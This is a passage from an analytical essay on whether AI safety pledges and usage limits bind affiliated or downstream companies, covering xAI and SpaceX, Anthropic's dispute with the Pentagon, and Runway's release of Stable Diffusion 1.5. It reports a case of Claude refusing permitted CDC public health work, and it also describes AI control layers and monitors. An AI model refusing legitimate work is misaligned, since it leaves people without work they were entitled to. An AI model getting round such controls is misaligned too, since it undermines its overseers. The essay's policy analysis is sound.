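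An asset purchase puts a safety pledge at the most risk, because the company that made the pledge may have nothing left to apply it to. American courts sometimes hold the buyer liable for the seller's debts, for example when the buyer agreed to take them on or is really the old company under a new name. But they can't transfer a pledge to the buyer this way if it never created a legal liability.

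SpaceX acquired xAI through a merger, but xAI remained a separate company. The prospectus refers to X.AI Holdings Corp. before the deal and X.AI Holdings LLC after it, as one would expect from a triangular merger, in which the target merges into a subsidiary that the buyer has set up for the purpose. The subsidiary takes on the target's obligations, but the buyer, as a separate legal person, does not. The June 2026 safety framework is consistent with this, since its promises are made by "xAI LLC" and it does not mention SpaceX. SpaceX describes Grok to investors as "our family of frontier models", which shows that it considers the models its own, but not that it has adopted xAI's promises about them.

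American consumer law gives some protection to a company's public promises when its ownership changes. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises, and that both could be violating the law on deceptive practices if it did not. Two years later, WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook, after announcing a new policy and giving existing users a limited chance to opt out. If the FTC took the same view of safety promises, SpaceX could not treat xAI's framework as cancelled by the merger, though xAI could still publish a weaker one.

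Brazil's Supreme Court has gone much further in treating Musk's companies as one. In August 2024 it froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over X's alleged violations of Brazilian law. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and it complains in its prospectus that Musk was the only link between them. The case concerned orders that a court could already enforce against X, so it gives little reason to expect a court to hold SpaceX to xAI's voluntary pledges.

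### The Seoul commitments and the EU code after the merger

The Seoul commitments bind "organisations", which could mean a legal entity, a corporate group, or a laboratory and its staff. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated in February 2025, a year before SpaceX bought xAI. If SpaceX trained the next Grok under its own name, it could truthfully say that it had never signed them.

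The merger would be a poor excuse for dropping xAI's safety pledges. The engineers, computers and controlling shareholder would be the same, and a pledge would be worth very little if it lapsed whenever a group moved its laboratory to another subsidiary. It is more sensible to read the commitments as applying to the work wherever in the group it is done, but nobody has the power to impose that reading on SpaceX.

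The EU AI Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a model, which is roughly whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. For Grok, that currently appears to be xAI LLC. If SpaceX started offering Grok as its own product, it would probably become the provider and take on the Act's duties, even if it had promised nothing. xAI's signature on the code would not transfer to SpaceX, so SpaceX would have to sign the code itself or show by other means that it complied with the Act.

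The choice of company could also affect the size of a fine. The Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on 2025 revenue, 3% is about $96 million for xAI and X together and about $560 million for the whole SpaceX group. It is not settled whether the Commission can count a parent's turnover when the provider is a subsidiary.

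### California's revenue test

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals with corporate groups more carefully than the Seoul commitments do. It has applied since 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its main duties are to publish a safety framework, report on each new model before release, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and report critical safety incidents. Only the largest developers must publish the framework and send the risk assessments.

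Three definitions determine who has which duties:

- A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model or begins to, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.
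- An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries.

The relevant revenue for 2026 is that of 2025. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) gives xAI's figure, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives the whole group's. The rest comes from Tunguz's (2026) breakdown of SpaceX's revenue.

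| Business | Revenue in 2025 | Multiple of the $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, including X | $3.2 billion | 6.4 |
| Starlink and space launches | $15.5 billion | 31 |
| The whole group | $18.67 billion | 37 |

xAI is a large frontier developer with or without SpaceX, provided its models meet the computing threshold. The affiliate rule could still have mattered, because the $3.2 billion includes X's advertising and subscriptions, and the laboratory by itself may well have earned less than $500 million. Without the rule, Musk could have kept the laboratory in a separate small company and avoided the heavier duties. With it, the merger made no difference to xAI's status. SpaceX was still only a sister company when the law took effect, but Musk controlled both, so its revenue already counted.

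An affiliate's revenue counts only towards the developer's size. The duties fall on the developer, so SpaceX does not become liable for xAI's failures merely because its revenue was counted. SpaceX would have those duties only if it trained a frontier model itself. This may leave a gap for asset purchases, since a buyer that runs a finished model and does no large-scale training of its own may not be a frontier developer.

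Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it does not, or if it makes materially misleading statements about its compliance, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At its 2025 rate, the SpaceX group takes in that much about every 28 minutes. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than one the governor had vetoed the year before.

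The law nevertheless changes the status of xAI's framework. If an employee secretly deleted the instructions that make Grok refuse dangerous requests, xAI would now arguably be in breach of its framework, and blaming the employee would not obviously be a defence. The law would still not cover the false claims about South Africa, because it concerns catastrophic harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

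xAI dated its December framework two days before the law took effect and stated in it that the framework complied. The June 2026 version has the same title but does not mention California. It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without saying what they are. If it replaced the December version, dropping the numerical limits was probably a material change, and the law requires a developer to publish its reasons for such a change within 30 days. xAI may instead intend the June version for Europe and keep the older one for California, in which case two frameworks with different promises apply to the same models.

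### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026) lists the name and company under each signature: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for "XAI". Musk's place card at the lunch beforehand read "Space X, Tesla, X", but the accord named none of those companies. Tesla, which trains AI models for its cars and robots, is not a subsidiary of SpaceX.

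The accord sets out four layers of control, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed dates for these layers with the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

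| Layer | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and has problems fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
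| An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Reports of the December meeting give different names for Musk's company. CNA calls it SpaceX, while Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) calls it "SpaceXSI". The laboratory now uses the name SpaceXAI, and "SpaceXSI" is apparently a version of that name adapted to the administration's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

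The name matters most for the board committee. A wholly owned LLC such as xAI need not have a board, and if it has one, its parent can replace the members at will. The fourth layer therefore adds something only if the committee belongs to SpaceX's board. SpaceX told investors that it would use stock exchange exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder, so it need not have a majority of independent directors. US listing rules still require it to have an independent audit committee, so it should have enough independent directors to form a safety committee. But Musk has the votes to choose every director, including those who would judge whether xAI had kept the promise he signed.

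SpaceX could argue that Musk, though also its chief executive, signed only for its subsidiary. That argument became much weaker in December. CNA's account implies that SpaceX's representatives agreed to the dates. If they did, SpaceX made those promises itself, whatever the original signature covered.

Tesla Mag reports that the accord contains no sanctions for either company if it breaks the accord, and that Trump called it morally binding. The FTC could still act if either company misled consumers about its compliance, and SpaceX's investors might sue if it misled them. The contract with the external auditor, due by the end of December, should give outsiders their first good evidence of who is bound. If xAI LLC hires the auditor to examine only the models it has already released, SpaceX will have kept the promise narrow. If SpaceX's board hires the auditor and gives it access to every frontier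 model the group trains, the auditor could keep examining the work even if Musk moves it elsewhere within SpaceX.

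## Anthropic's usage limits, Palantir and the Pentagon

Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, so he can make either company keep a promise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, owns none of the companies that supply Claude to the US military and can hold them to its rules only through contracts. Those rules forbid mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, the Defense Secretary announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

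### How a limit passes down a chain of contracts

A developer usually sets out what customers may do with a model in a usage policy, which direct buyers accept in their contract. But customers often get the model through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into its own software, and they may have no contract with the developer. The developer therefore needs a flow-down clause, which obliges the integrator to impose the same limits on its customers.

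Suppose a developer's contract with an integrator forbids using its model to identify faces in a crowd, and adds: "The integrator shall include this restriction in every agreement under which a customer uses the model, and shall require customers to include it in theirs." The integrator sells its software to a police force, which hires a contractor to run it. If everyone follows the clause, the contractor promises the police not to use the model this way, the police promise the integrator, and the integrator promises the developer.

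Normally only the party that received a promise can enforce it. If the contractor scans a crowd, the developer usually cannot sue the contractor unless the contractor's agreement was meant to give the developer that right. Otherwise the developer has to complain to the integrator, which may not want to sue its own customer. If the integrator left the restriction out of its agreement with the police, the developer can sue the integrator, but the police never accepted the restriction and can keep scanning.

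### Two routes into the Pentagon

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, and with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The partnership was meant to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* (2026). Albergotti (2026) reports in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude became available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform.

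The most detailed public account of the terms is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled largely for Anthropic. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on the partners' platforms. In July 2025 Anthropic also made a two-year agreement directly with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to help it bring AI into its work.

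The partners that supplied Claude to the Pentagon agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin did not say what the partners' own contracts with the Pentagon contained. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, described the terms as part of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". The integrator had clearly accepted the limits, but it is less clear whether the Pentagon had promised anyone that it would respect them when using Claude through the integrator.

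### What Anthropic could know and enforce

Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an official used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably find out only if someone at Palantir, in the government or in the press told it.

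Palantir was an unlikely company to enforce the limits. Albergotti reports that, on principle, it does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. A lawsuit would also have been a slow way to stop a breach, if it worked at all. Even a company with a direct federal contract can usually win only money for a breach, because American courts rarely order the government to perform a contract.

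The policy did have some effect when customers asked for permission. In September 2025, according to Albergotti, contractors working with federal law enforcement asked Anthropic to allow tasks that its rules prohibited, including surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic declined. Those contractors had read the policy and took it seriously enough to ask, but a contractor willing to ignore it would have had no reason to.

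Training can impose a limit without anyone's agreement, because a model trained to refuse a task will tend to refuse it wherever it is installed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The training had restricted public health work, which Anthropic had no wish to obstruct.

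### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a term that would let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. An integrator that had promised Anthropic it would forbid certain uses might now have to promise the Pentagon it would allow them. Unless Anthropic changed its policy, the integrator could keep both promises only by offering the Pentagon a different model.

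Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two main reasons for the limits. He thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans. Albergotti objects that the maker of a fighter jet may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but does not demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. This comparison works fairly well against Amodei's argument about weapons, but not against his argument about surveillance, which is largely a concern that Claude would be too effective.

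The Pentagon's case was partly practical. A senior official told Axios that the boundaries of the two prohibited areas were unclear, and that the military could not negotiate over individual uses or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Military planners also feared depending on Palantir's software and then learning during an operation that they could no longer use it.

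That is a serious concern, because it isn't obvious where "mass surveillance" begins, and a commander cannot wait for lawyers to decide. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If so, the offer was meant to make the limits more flexible, but it would also have given Anthropic a say just when a commander had no time to wait. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. The two sides could have reduced the problem by defining both terms more precisely in advance, and they were still exchanging drafts in March.

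### The Maduro raid and the question to Palantir

In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Albergotti reports that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's platform, but he thinks Claude played no meaningful role in the capture. He says language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a custom application Palantir builds.

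What happened next is disputed. The official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied Anthropic "might disapprove". A senior defence official gave Albergotti a similar account, saying that the subject came up at a regular meeting between the two companies and that the alarmed Palantir executive reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and said it had not discussed the matter with any industry partner outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

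These accounts conflict a little less than they seem to, because Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical conversation that the Palantir executive took as criticism. Lin noted that the government's records did not show whether the executive's question was about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. The records also did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

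Neither side maintains that the raid broke the limits. Michael wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic had questioned, and Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection. The appeals court in Washington later put more weight on the episode. Its opinion, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, referred to "alarm by the DoW and the prime contractor" and to doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. (DoW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

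If an Anthropic executive did ask about the raid, asking was one of the few ways the company could check whether its policy was being followed. A developer that cannot see the prompts has to ask the integrator, whose most important customer may resent the question. A contract could make such questions routine, for example by requiring the integrator to confirm every quarter that it knows of no breach, so that nobody would have to guess why Anthropic was asking.

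### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out.

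About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under those terms, a company that made boots for the army could not have used Claude to write advertisements for its hiking boots. Earlier that month, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* had reported that a designation would require military suppliers to certify that they did not use Claude. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten largest US companies were its customers.

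The formal documents were narrower. A letter Anthropic received on 4 March barred it from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told officials to add the ban to all current and future contracts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), contractors could not use the products in their work for the department. Under these terms, the boot maker could keep its advertisements, but a software firm could not use Claude on a Pentagon project.

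Like Anthropic, the Pentagon used a term that each contractor has to accept and pass on. The Pentagon had far more power to enforce it, because it could inspect its contractors, demand certificates from them and stop paying them.

Hegseth never withdrew the broader announcement. In court the government conceded that no statute authorised it, and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he lacked the power to order it. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth ran the department and had said the ban took immediate effect, and because the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by refusing new contracts to companies that ignored it.

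The announcement also affected companies it could not legally bind. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### The ruling in California

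Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that challenges to the second designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement before Judge Lin in California. She suspended all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled against the government on most of the claims.

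The first designation relied on a statute about the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read the statute as covering hidden attacks, such as malicious code. Anthropic had stated its usage limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In her view, a company does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on particular contract terms.

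She also found that the government's evidence did not support its fears. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model. But the Pentagon decides when to install each new model, and tests it first.

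Officials had not acted as if they believed the warning, either. Three days before the announcements, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Michael had also written the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's rules assigned it to a different under secretary. The government never explained why a milder step, such as buying another company's model, would not have been enough.

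Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo had said that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting on its accusations without first giving Anthropic a chance to answer them. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

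The ruling did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits or to keep using Claude. It protects a supplier from some kinds of punishment for insisting on such limits, but the customer can still refuse the limits and buy elsewhere.

The government had appealed against the March order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government would probably appeal against the August ruling too. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported a permanent injunction and no further action in the case.

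### The second designation

The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

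| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does an open limit on use count? | No | Yes, if the supplier builds it into the product |
| Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic | Mainly its public criticism | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
| Was the notice to Anthropic adequate? | No, it should have come first | Yes, it came promptly and Anthropic could respond |
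| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Much of the D.C. Circuit's ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words, such as "maliciously", showed that Congress meant hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed, writing that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its reasons do not matter. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that the company acts "with noble intentions".

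Katsas thought Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contractual limits through training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The government had given up its claim about altering installed models, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The law firm points out that the court also relied on past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

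Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect the government from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the designation.

The majority has a point about predictability. A soldier who knows every word of the contract still cannot be certain what a trained model will refuse to do, and tests cannot cover every situation. But the majority's definition of manipulation is very broad. It would seem to cover a drone whose maker programs it not to fly near airports, even if the manual clearly states the restriction. The refusals at the public health agency are also weak evidence about Claude Gov, because that agency was using a different model.

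The ruling leaves developers with a difficult choice between putting a limit only in a contract and training the model to observe it. A customer on a classified network can break a contractual limit without the developer seeing. Training makes the limit much more likely to hold, but the Pentagon can treat that training as a supply-chain risk. Google's classified contract avoids the conflict by giving the company no veto over lawful uses.

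Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It complained that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

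The second designation remains in force. The National Law Review's October analysis advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, and to check what any certificate commits them to. A subcontractor may not know that a tool it bought from another firm runs on Claude, so even the Pentagon's prohibition depends on each company knowing what its suppliers use.

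### Promises that depend on a developer's own suppliers

Anthropic faces the same difficulty with its own vendors. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. A promise to restrict access to such a model also covers any outside vendor that tests or hosts it. If a vendor lets someone else in, the restriction has failed, even if everyone at Anthropic followed the rules.

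Anthropic is in a much stronger position here than it was with the Pentagon, because it is the vendor's customer. It can require the vendor to impose the same access rules on its subcontractors, insist on seeing the access records, and withdraw the model if the vendor breaks the rules. It also has less excuse for not checking, since no classified network prevents it from doing so.

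## The release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by one of its developers

In October 2022 Runway, a New York company that makes AI tools for video and images, published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, a model it had helped develop that turns written descriptions into images. Stability AI, the London start-up that many people took to be the model's maker, had been holding the version back because of concerns about misuse. The model's developers have never published a contract about who could release it, whereas Anthropic used contracts to pass its limits on to the companies that supplied Claude.

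### Who made Stable Diffusion

The model grew out of research by Björn Ommer's group, CompVis, at Heidelberg University and later LMU Munich. In December 2021 Robin Rombach of CompVis, Patrick Esser of Runway and others published a paper on latent diffusion, a method that produces an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it. The compression saves so much computing power that people could later run Stable Diffusion on a home computer. CompVis published its own code and weights at the same time, without Stability's help.

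Stability joined later and supplied the computers. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, agreed to give Rombach and a colleague access to a cluster in Amazon's cloud. The fullest public record of the arrangement is the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright and trade mark case brought by the photo agency Getty. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the cluster had 4,000 high-end chips and the training took about a month. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* puts the cost at $600,000, though Mostaque hinted that it was much lower.

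Versions 1.1 to 1.4 came out on 22 August 2022. CompVis put the weights on its Hugging Face page. Stability announced the release, linked to that page and offered version 1.4 through its service, DreamStudio.

The parties have described their roles differently. Stability's launch announcement credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work, and Mostaque told Weights & Biases that his company's role was to be "a catalyst". LMU Munich's *Structures in the fog* (2023) calls Ommer the developer. According to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), Ommer told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability "did not even know about this thing when we created it". Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ommer was probably talking about the underlying method, which the researchers had worked out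 before Stability got involved.

None of them settles who could decide on a release. In a chat on 26 July 2022, Mostaque wrote that "we" would release the model through both CompVis and Stability, and that Esser and Rombach wanted to use the Apache licence, which does not restrict how people use the software. The group eventually chose a stricter licence, so the parties had evidently discussed terms. Mostaque also said he did not want checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to spread before the launch, but added "after launch all good". A passing remark in a chat does not waive anyone's rights, but it may have suggested to the others that they could publish later checkpoints themselves.

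### The events of October 2022

By then the earlier versions had attracted political attention. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) reports that Representative Anna Eshoo of California wrote to two White House offices about the model on 22 September. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduced, she described an "unsafe release" by Stability AI and asked the administration to consider measures including export controls.

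Eshoo had good reason to worry. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) explains that Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could easily turn it off. The training data included sexual images, some of them of children, and people later built effective tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. DreamBooth, a technique published that September, could adapt such a model to a particular subject using three to five pictures.

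Stability said it delayed version 1.5 because of similar concerns. Daniel Jeffries, then its chief information officer, wrote in a public post that the company had slowed down because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses.

Runway published the weights of version 1.5 on Hugging Face on 20 October. Stability asked Hugging Face to take them down. A Hugging Face staff member with the username julien-c responded in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, and reported that Stability had called the model "a leak of their IP". Hugging Face did not know what agreements the two companies had, "if any", and was still waiting for a formal legal request. It marked the model as having disputed rights, reserved the option of disabling the page, and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

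Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, wrote that version 1.5 continued research that Runway had helped create and publish, that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, and that it was under an open licence. He said there had been "no breach of IP" and thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability's legal team then withdrew its request, without giving a reason in the thread, and Hugging Face closed the matter.

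Other people in the thread argued about who had behaved worse. Some accused Runway of taking a model that belonged to Stability, while others thanked it for keeping Stability's promise to its users that 1.5 was coming. One commenter suspected that Runway had agreed not to release the model, but nobody produced such an agreement.

Several commenters objected that Runway had used the name Stable Diffusion, which the public associated with Stability. Another pointed out that Hugging Face had just presented a different Runway model as the official version of Stable Diffusion for filling in parts of an image. The High Court later called version 1.5 "unofficial", but in 2022 no body had clear authority to make a version official, so outsiders had to guess from the name and the page it appeared on. In August, an engineer at Hugging Face had foreseen part of this problem and suggested giving the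 academic model and Stability's service different names. Separate names would have shown users whose release it was, but Runway could still have released the model.

### What the licence allowed

Versions 1.1 to 1.4 were released under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which identifies the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" and names neither company. It gives everyone a free, irrevocable right to copy, alter and distribute the model and anything derived from it, as long as they pass on certain limits on use. The developers had made version 1.5 by training version 1.2 for a further 595,000 steps, compared with 225,000 for version 1.4. Version 1.5 is therefore a derivative of 1.2, and the licence allowed Runway, like anyone else, to make and publish it.

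Stable Diffusion's licence permits people to publish their derivatives but does not require them to. One commenter therefore went too far in concluding that nobody could ever steal a version because the licence makes every derivative free to all. If a stranger had broken into Stability's servers and copied version 1.5, the licence on version 1.2 would have been a poor defence. Runway's position was much stronger, because its employee had helped develop the model and it apparently had its copy through that work.

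To stop Runway, Stability needed a right of its own in version 1.5, and supplying computers does not normally create one unless the developer agrees to it. CompVis had also called Stability's contribution to the earlier versions a "generous compute donation", and a donor does not control the result unless that was a condition of the gift.

Stability's best argument may have rested on an unusual rule in English copyright law. If a computer generates a work that has no human author, the law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it as the author. Stability could have argued that it made such arrangements by providing the cluster. But the researchers had designed and trained the model, so their claim was at least as good. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all.

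Rombach, one of the two named owners, joined Stability as head of research that autumn, while the other, Esser, was at Runway. In American law, one co-owner of a copyright can usually publish the work without the other's consent, but English and German law generally require every co-owner's consent. Rombach might therefore have had a veto that Stability lacked. He had already allowed everyone to publish derivatives of version 1.2 under the open licence, which weakens this argument, but the licence would not cover anything new that he had contributed to version 1.5.

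A contract could have given Stability a veto over the release regardless of who owned the weights. Valenzuela denied any breach of intellectual property, but Runway could still have promised to wait. Stability's quick retreat suggests it had no clear promise of this kind, though a company facing many angry users might also drop a valid claim.

In the Getty case, Stability argued almost the opposite about the earlier versions. It called its investment speculative and said nothing indicated that it had received anything in return "other than goodwill". Getty replied that Stability would not have lent its computers unless the researchers were working on its behalf or for its benefit, and produced emails in which Mostaque referred to "our" model. The judge, Joanna Smith, thought collaborators would use such language. She found that Stability had not been the "moving force" behind publication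 on CompVis's pages and was not directly liable for it.

Stability wanted control in 2022, but by 2025 it wanted to avoid liability. Smith's ruling gives Runway some indirect support, because it treats supplying computing power as helping with someone else's project. However, a company can avoid liability for a release and still have a contractual right to prevent one. Getty had dropped version 1.5 from its claim, and Smith did not decide who owned any version. In May 2026 Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed an appeal as pending.

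### The least patient developer decides

Stability had full authority over what it published, but its decision to wait did not bind Runway in practice or, as far as anyone has shown, in law. If Stability had promised Eshoo to keep version 1.5 private until it was safe, it could have kept that promise and the model would still have been online by the end of October. She would have needed the same promise from Runway and anyone else who had the weights, but her letter named only Stability.

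The risk that someone will publish a model's weights grows quickly with the number of organisations that hold them. If three organisations hold the weights and each independently has a one-in-five chance of publishing them this month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With ten organisations it is 89%. Real developers talk to each other, so their decisions are not independent, and a respected colleague's objections might persuade the others to wait. Competition has the opposite effect, because a developer that expects a partner to publish first and take the credit has a reason to publish sooner.

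This can happen even when everyone means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the unilateralist's curse. If several people share a goal but judge an action's effects differently, and any of them can take the action alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is likely to act. They suggest that each person should therefore be more reluctant to act alone than they would be if they relied only on their own judgment, for example by deferring to the majority.

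Runway could have answered that the delay was the mistake. Version 1.4 had been public for two months, people already knew how to turn off its filter, and version 1.5 was only a closely related model with more training, so keeping it private would have prevented little new harm. This argument strongly supports releasing version 1.5, but it only weakly supports letting any developer decide alone, because the next model might be far more dangerous.

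### What would have given Stability a say

The developers could have prevented the dispute in at least three ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
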